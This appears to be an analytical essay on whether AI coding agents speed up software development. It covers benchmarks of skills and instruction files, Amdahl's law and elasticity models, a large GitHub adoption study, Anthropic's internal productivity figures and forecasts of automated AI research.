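| Model | Passed without skills | Passed with skills | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
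| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |

With Opus 4.7, skills added 11.1 points, while switching to Opus 4.8 without skills added 3.6. But with GPT-5.4 Mini, skills added 11.5 points, while switching to GPT-5.5 added 21.6. Skills added more than a small model upgrade but less than a large one, so neither comparison shows whether knowledge or general ability matters more overall. A larger model has also usually learned more, so even the 21.6 points are partly a gain in knowledge.

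Flash Lite gained only about a fifth as much from skills as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A weak model may be unable to use the knowledge it receives, just as a beginner gets little from an expert's notes. If so, greater ability makes knowledge more valuable and doesn't simply replace it. But models that do better without skills don't always gain more from them. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 41.1% of the tasks without skills, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and gained only 7.1 points from skills.

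The gains from skills on ordinary work are probably smaller than these. When choosing tasks, Li and colleagues rejected those on which skills made no measurable difference, so the remaining tasks favour skills. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1, so more knowledge was not always better. Results were worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some cases a skill led the agent to replace a simple method that worked with an elaborate one that didn't.

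Skills contain mostly professional knowledge that would be useful to many employers. Repository instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are closer to local knowledge. They describe how a particular codebase works, which commands an agent should run and which conventions it should follow. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help, using four agents and 138 tasks from 12 little-known projects whose developers had written instruction files.

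The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Files that AI models wrote lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly worse than the developers' files. Both kinds increased costs by around 20%. The agents did follow the instructions. They ran more tests, and they used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the codebase didn't help them find the right files sooner, probably because they could search the code themselves.

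A smaller experiment reached a similar result with newer models. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. With so few tasks, the experiment would often have failed to detect even a 30-point difference.

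Khatri also inspected four attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that they failed because of poor implementation, not missing knowledge of the project. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it waited for a failure and retried. Yet a developer on that project might have known from experience that waiting for a failure causes trouble, so skill and knowledge are not always easy to separate.

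One instruction file seems to have saved time without changing the success rate. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, the kind of fact a newcomer would learn from a colleague on the first day. Claude Code then ran the suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. The result comes from only five tasks and could be chance, but it suggests that studies of success rates can miss some of the value of local knowledge.

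These experiments do not show that agents can do without local knowledge. Many of the original problem reports in Gloaguen and colleagues' projects were too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI model use the known solution to rewrite them with detailed specifications and expected behaviour. An engineer given such a description would not need to ask what the customer meant. The instruction files also consisted largely of information an agent could learn from the code. Nobody in these experiments tested a note such as "our largest customer relies on this rounding", which an agent could not have worked out. Khatri leaves open whether a file with such facts would help.

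### Can an AI system learn on the job?

Even if AI systems lack local knowledge today, they might acquire it faster than engineers do. They can do so in several ways, each suited to a different kind of knowledge.

The simplest way to give a model this knowledge is to put it in the model's context, the text it can use while it works. An agent investigating the double charges could read the payment code, two years of error logs and every message between the company and the large customer. This can take only minutes, and nobody has to decide beforehand which message will matter. But a company may have far more text than fits, and earlier research that Khatri cites found that models often made poor use of material in the middle of a long context. The model also loses what it read when the session ends, unless something saves it.

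Written instructions solve the second problem for facts that someone has noticed and recorded. A warning about slow tests or a customer's rounding rules takes very little space. Instructions work less well for teaching a sense of when a fact applies, which is the part of a program's theory that Naur thought documents could not convey. They also go out of date, and an agent that follows an outdated instruction may do worse than one without it.

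An agent could instead write its own notes and look them up in later sessions. Li and colleagues found that agents did 8 to 12 percentage points worse when they wrote their own skills before starting a task than with no skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, drew on an earlier version of the benchmark, where the loss was only 1.3 points, and suggested that models cannot yet reliably write knowledge that helps them.

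But those agents wrote their notes before they had done any of the work, so it isn't surprising that the notes weren't useful. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed wrong advice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can't gain knowledge by writing down what it already believes, but it hardly tests whether an agent could learn from a failed repair and write a note that prevents another failure.

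Further training changes the model itself, so the model could in principle acquire a veteran's ability to spot problems as well as facts about the code. But a single codebase offers far fewer examples than the programming problems on which companies train models, and many of the codebase's examples have no clear pass or fail. The billing system may have had only six serious payment faults in five years. An engineer can learn a lot from six faults because she remembers the arguments about each one and what happened afterwards. Training a model on six examples could easily teach it the wrong lesson, and a company would also have to check that the training had not made the model worse at something else.

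AI systems have a large advantage over people in sharing and retaining knowledge. If ten engineers need to know why the odd rounding must stay, the company has to make sure all ten learn the reason, then teach it to a replacement when one leaves. Once an AI agent has recorded the reason in a shared store, every copy can use it immediately, and it isn't lost through staff departures. Such a system could therefore avoid part of the extra effort that COCOMO II associates with high staff turnover.

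Sharing spreads mistaken lessons as quickly as correct ones. It also helps mainly within one company, because the knowledge is local and customers may not allow an AI company to train on their private code. Running many copies can't make events happen sooner. If the billing fault appears once a month, a thousand agents will wait as long as one engineer for the next case, unless they can reproduce it or find enough traces of it in old records.

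AI systems can acquire much of what a company has written down faster than any new employee can, so the claim that they cannot acquire local knowledge quickly is too strong. They have no similar advantage with knowledge that exists only in someone's memory, or that nobody will have until something breaks.

### When an automatic check replaces local knowledge

Sometimes an AI system doesn't need the original programmers' knowledge at all. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This work used to take teams of volunteers years, 404 Media reported that month in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. One of the volunteers' websites, decomp.dev, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

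Reconstructing a finished game's source code requires less local knowledge than it appears to. The game usually lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they used in the code, and nobody from the original team is there to explain it. But a computer can check the reconstruction against the original, as TechSpot points out in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). In the strictest version of this work, an agent writes source code for a small part of the game, converts it into machine instructions and compares them with the original ones. If they differ, it tries again. The agent can reproduce a character's jump this way without any information about why a programmer designed it as they did.

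This is a strong counterexample to the claim that AI can do little with an unfamiliar program until someone has taught it. Greater general ability helps because a better model needs fewer attempts, though even a weaker one can make many. But the hobbyists fixed the goal in advance. A team that wanted to change the game, say by making it fairer to beginners, would have to decide what "fairer" meant and could no longer use the original as its standard.

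An old bank system is the opposite case. Suppose a bank wants to replace a forty-year-old program that calculates interest, and the people who wrote it have retired. An agent could run the old and new programs on last year's accounts and compare the results, much as the hobbyists do. That would catch many mistakes, but it wouldn't cover a type of account that only three customers still have and that pays interest every fifth year.

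It also would not reveal rules that were never in the program. If a clerk corrects a few dozen accounts by hand each December before the calculation runs, the new program could match the old one exactly and still pay the wrong interest after she leaves. The bank probably also wants to fix some of the old program's mistakes, which a perfect copy would preserve.

A more capable model could compare the program with the bank's written rules and list every difference in an afternoon. Someone would then have to say which differences were errors and which reflected promises to customers. The model could interview the clerk, and might ask better questions than a junior engineer would, but it would still depend on her remembering the December corrections and thinking them worth mentioning.

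## How far faster coding speeds up software development

A model might rewrite the bank's interest program in a day. The bank would still have to interview the clerk, decide which old mistakes to keep, and run both programs side by side until it trusted the new one. The time saved depends on how much of the project would otherwise have gone to coding.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. It applies to any work in which only one part gets faster:

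overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the total time that the sped-up part originally took, and k is how many times as fast that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of them coding. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 5 days and the project takes 55, so the project is 1.8 times as fast. If coding becomes a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 50.5 days. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so faster coding can never make the project more than twice as fast.

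The ceiling depends only on s. If coding was 30% of the work, the project can become at most 1.4 times as fast, and if it was 80%, five times. The law also assumes that the other work stays the same, but it may grow or shrink. Reviewing code that nobody on the team wrote may take longer. But an engineer might also use faster coding to avoid other work, for example by building three versions of a screen instead of holding four meetings about it.

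### When one kind of work can replace another

Economists describe this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the example of left and right shoes. Inputs with a high elasticity can easily replace each other, like butter and margarine.

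A constant-elasticity production function turns this number into a prediction about output. If coding output is multiplied by A and all the other work by B, final output is multiplied by

(w × A^r + (1 − w) × B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity is σ, and w is the weight of coding. Take an elasticity of 0.25, which makes r equal to −3, and give coding and other work equal weights for illustration. Doubling coding output while the other work stays the same gives (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.21. Unlimited coding output gives only 1.26. Other elasticities give very different answers:

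| Elasticity | Coding output doubles | Coding output rises tenfold | Unlimited coding output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |

The second row matches Amdahl's law, but Amdahl's law assumes that engineers put the time they save on coding into the rest of the work, while the table keeps the effort spent on everything else fixed. Kwa uses a version of the formula in which people can move their time, which raises the maximum gain at an elasticity of 0.25 from 1.26 times to 2.5 times. A low elasticity therefore limits a company much less if it can turn programmers into reviewers.

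### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of how coding gains carry through to finished software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The developers had adopted one of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; supervised agents, which edit files and run code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and submit a finished proposal.

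In a matched event study, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They then compared how far each person's weekly activity departed from its earlier average. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

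| Stage | Autocomplete | Added by supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
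| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. Each figure is the sum of results from different groups of developers, some from 2022 and some from 2025, so no single group showed the whole increase.

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid plan showed no lasting gain, and people who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, far less than the 109% increase for supervised agents. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect also rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Adopting the AI tools therefore probably caused much of the increase in commits. But the average overstates the gain for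 a busy professional, since supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

The estimate for releases is the least certain. Most developers had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so the comparison had to leave them out. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of the two other supervised agents. Counting releases also ignores their size, so a team that releases on a fixed monthly schedule could double its useful work without any increase in the count.

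To explain the pattern, the study treats software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with new effort. An elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output best fitted the autocomplete results, the only ones used to estimate them. Demirer and colleagues assumed neither number varied between stages, and they call this evidence suggestive.

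The fitted numbers imply that unlimited code, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by only 9%. The gain would be 59% at the next stage after coding, then shrink to 32%, 20% and 14% before reaching releases. Yet supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. If the model is roughly right, agents must already be helping with later stages as well as producing more code. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the earlier stages, where agents increased files, commits and pull requests far more than their effect on lines of code would predict.

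More software is being released, but total use of new software has not increased. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered a little after years of decline. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate. On the three stores with usage data, the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase.

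During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may still have helped people find ones that suited them better, though Demirer and colleagues take the rise to rule this out. The share with at least ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, so a 50% increase in new apps would keep the number reaching ten ratings the same. The number of new iPhone apps has since risen by more than 50%.

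### Why the later stages hold work back

The later stages of development may limit output because they require local knowledge and judgement. For example, a company may have only one veteran engineer who can see that a tidy fix to the billing code would break its unusual rounding. If AI produces three times as many proposed changes, he has to check three times as many.

Evidence on checking gives this some support. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, and compares the lengths at which AI fails half the time on different kinds of task. Redwood estimates that this length is around 20 times greater for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than for METR's standard set. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to a half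 of the length for METR's set. AI does best where a computer can check the work instead of a human reviewer, as with the reconstructed video games.

But Demirer and colleagues did not measure what anyone knew, and other explanations fit their results. The simplest is that later stages take time no matter who does them. A reviewer with no special knowledge still needs an hour to read a long change. The early tools sped up typing but not reading, so reading would have become the bottleneck even if it were easier than typing.

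Another possibility is weak demand. Much of the code on GitHub belongs to hobby projects or to small tools that already do their job. Their owners may have no reason to publish new versions more often. App users also have limited time, so many more good apps could leave total use unchanged.

Faster coding also makes low-value projects worth starting. Someone who would never have spent a month on an app for tracking houseplants may spend an evening building one with an agent, then lose interest. This would raise the number of commits and projects much more than the number of releases, and would produce many apps that hardly anyone uses.

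Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the developers in the study, who had all adopted AI, but it may matter more in the app stores. *Who is using AI to code?*, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimates from more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. People also take time to change how they work. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect on releases built up gradually, so 30 weeks may have been too short to see all of it.

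A better test would compare projects by who reviews the code. Someone who maintains a small program alone already has the knowledge specific to it. If missing knowledge is the bottleneck, a larger share of the coding gain should reach releases in these programs than in big shared codebases. If demand is the bottleneck, the share should be similar in both. For now, the app store data point more towards weak demand and low-value projects. Missing knowledge is probably a stronger explanation for the internal software of banks and other companies, which the study does not cover.

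### The figures from Anthropic

Demand is less of a problem for AI companies, because they can nearly always use another improvement to their models. Their figures are far higher than those from GitHub. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, according to an August estimate. Earlier in the year, staff thought AI had raised their output about fourfold.

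None of these figures says how much faster Anthropic develops software, and they do not contradict one another, because each measures something different:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 45 times | Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Whether the extra code is needed |
| 26% | Share of research and development work that Claude led in August | How much sooner the work was done |
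| About 4 times | Staff's own estimate of their output, spring 2026 | What they would have done without AI |
| About 2.5 times | Kwa's estimate of a researcher's output, second quarter of 2026 | Whether a line of code is worth as much as before |
| About 1.7 times | Faster AI progress that forecasters attribute to AI, autumn 2026 | How far other causes explain it |

Kwa's estimate starts from an earlier version of the first figure, in which Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI did not help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. With an elasticity of 1, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

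Elasticities from 0.5 to 2 all give similar estimates, between 2.75 and 2.91. If coding and other work cannot easily replace each other, researchers will shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster. For code output to rise 8-fold anyway, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which frees a great deal of time for other work. If the two replace each other easily, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding productivity explains the same 8-fold rise.

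Kwa lowers it to about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code most. He also thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is implausible at Anthropic, since researchers would then spend less than 17% of their time coding. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is lower, but it concerns a different chain of work and holds other effort fixed. Kwa's lower limit also assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. If Anthropic's AI writes twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real increase is 4-fold, and the case for a high elasticity weakens. Kwa notes that the calculation is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

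The 45-fold figure is much less informative. Under the same equations, it implies an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12 if it is 2. In the first case, each hour of coding would have to be about 550 times as productive as before. A more likely explanation is that many of the new lines add little. Kwa gives the example of colleagues who build a web page to display the links between a project's tasks, a page they would never have written by hand. The 8-fold and 45-fold figures may also differ in how people were counted and in their starting years, so they don't show that output rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

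The 26% is one of the indicators in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents. One set of Claude models studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and another set rated how far AI had automated it. AI counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, AI was at least an active collaborator in over 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it entirely alone.

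If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, then by Amdahl's law, the work as a whole would be 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks. Claude models supplied the ratings, so an error they share would affect the whole result.

The staff survey comes closest to asking about productivity, but people are poor judges of it, as METR's first developer trial showed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that AI's benefit was equivalent to the staff working about 1.55 times as fast, not four times, and that well-informed employees would probably agree with the lower figure. METR (2026) also urges caution about such surveys and about inferring research productivity from the amount of code produced.

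Even a true fourfold gain for staff would speed up AI progress by less than fourfold, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood's best guess was that it would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Kwa cites a formula that raises the staff speedup to the power of 0.55, which gives about 2.1. By that formula, his estimate of 2.5 for researchers corresponds to 1.65 for progress, close to the last figure in the table.

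### Extrapolating the uplift

The AI Futures Project has used estimates like these to forecast when AI will take over coding altogether. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

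In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made coding uplift their preferred way of forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, then estimate how fast the remainder doubles and extend the trend. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

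The doubling time matters most. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of only two months. Kokotajlo raised this to 3.5 months to correct for an unusually strong model, then raised it again, deferring partly to colleagues who expected slower growth. If he had kept 3.5 months, the date would have been November 2027. Constant exaggeration by the staff would not change the doubling time, but growing enthusiasm would make it look too short.

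Reaching this milestone would not necessarily transform software development. If coding were half the work, speeding it up 20-fold would make development overall only 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. For this reason, the group's fuller model also includes research taste and computing power.

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. Their main evidence was METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. From this they estimated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

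They now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that would lead a company to prefer having no human researchers to having the best ones without AI. Several methods gave these dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its work | Late 2027 |
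| Extend the growth in uplift for each point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Overall, the group expects this AI in 2027. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on the same METR report. The last method is also sensitive to its starting point. Its forecast moved later when Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that the acceleration had been 1.2-fold in May.

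The larger uncertainty is how much of Anthropic's speedup came from AI. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly explain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already passed this threshold. Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and hardly anyone credited coding agents. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it had made the same advance.

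If nostalgebraist is right, the 1.7 figure is too high and the November forecasts lose much of their basis. His explanation fits the timing well, but AI assistance also grew over the same period, and he has no direct evidence that separates the two. The forecasts are best read as conditional on METR's attribution being correct.

### A measure of results

Another way to avoid counting code is to measure what the work produced. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Thousands of useless lines of code would not lower the loss.

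Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the average probability its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

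This shows that the results improved faster, but not why. Larger computers and better ideas also lower the loss. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described its model of about March 2026 in similar terms. The date of the change also supports gw's explanation, because Claude was leading less than 1% of research and development at Anthropic in February. If OpenAI was similar, AI assistance can hardly have caused a break that month, though it could still have contributed to the rapid improvement since.

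Loss also misses part of what makes a model useful, because it leaves out everything models learn after pretraining through reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks such as writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. METR also noted in December that OpenAI's loss had broken its earlier trend while two general indices of capability had not, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is therefore not a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress, let alone in software development.

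### If AI takes over the limiting stages

People who expect bottlenecks to persist can point out that some stages wait for people or events. A customer takes three days to answer a question, and the December corrections happen once a year. Unwritten knowledge has to come from someone's memory. A company may also require a person to approve each change to a payment system, and faster coding gives that person more to read. People in the Claude Code study still made most of the planning decisions.

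The opposing argument is that AI can do the work in these stages too, and is already starting to. Autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests by more than the number of commits, which would not happen if they only produced more code for people to assemble. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Models can now choose some kinds of experiments better than specialists do.

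Review may limit how far faster coding speeds up software development. In Demirer and colleagues' model, an agent's work counts only after a person has reviewed it, so output depends on how much work a person can review in an hour. If the reviewer has to read every line, a faster agent hardly changes that amount. If the agent supplies tests that the reviewer trusts, the reviewer can cover far more in an hour, and if no review is needed, this stage is no longer a bottleneck.

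The earlier formulas show how much this matters. Coding is again half the work and becomes ten times as fast. The first column of the table shows what happens to the other half of the work.

| The other half of the work | Overall gain, Amdahl's law | Overall gain, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| Twice as fast | 3.33 | 2.51 |
| Three times as fast | 4.62 | 3.75 |
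| Ten times as fast | 10 | 10 |

With an elasticity of 0.25, making the other half of the work twice as fast doubles the overall speedup, from 1.26 to 2.51. Making coding a hundred times as fast instead of ten would add almost nothing. A low elasticity therefore holds back the overall speedup only while the limiting stages stay slow. Once AI speeds them up, software development speeds up by nearly as much, because earlier coding gains that had gone to waste take effect. A company could see little benefit from several better models in a row and then a large benefit from the next, if that was the first model it trusted to review code.

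AI can speed up a project greatly without taking over every stage, but even a short stage that it doesn't speed up limits the total gain. Suppose AI does 95 days' worth of work in a 100-day project ten times as fast, and the other 5 days are still spent waiting for the customer. The project then takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast as before. However much the model improves, the project cannot become more than 20 times as fast as it was originally unless the customer answers sooner.
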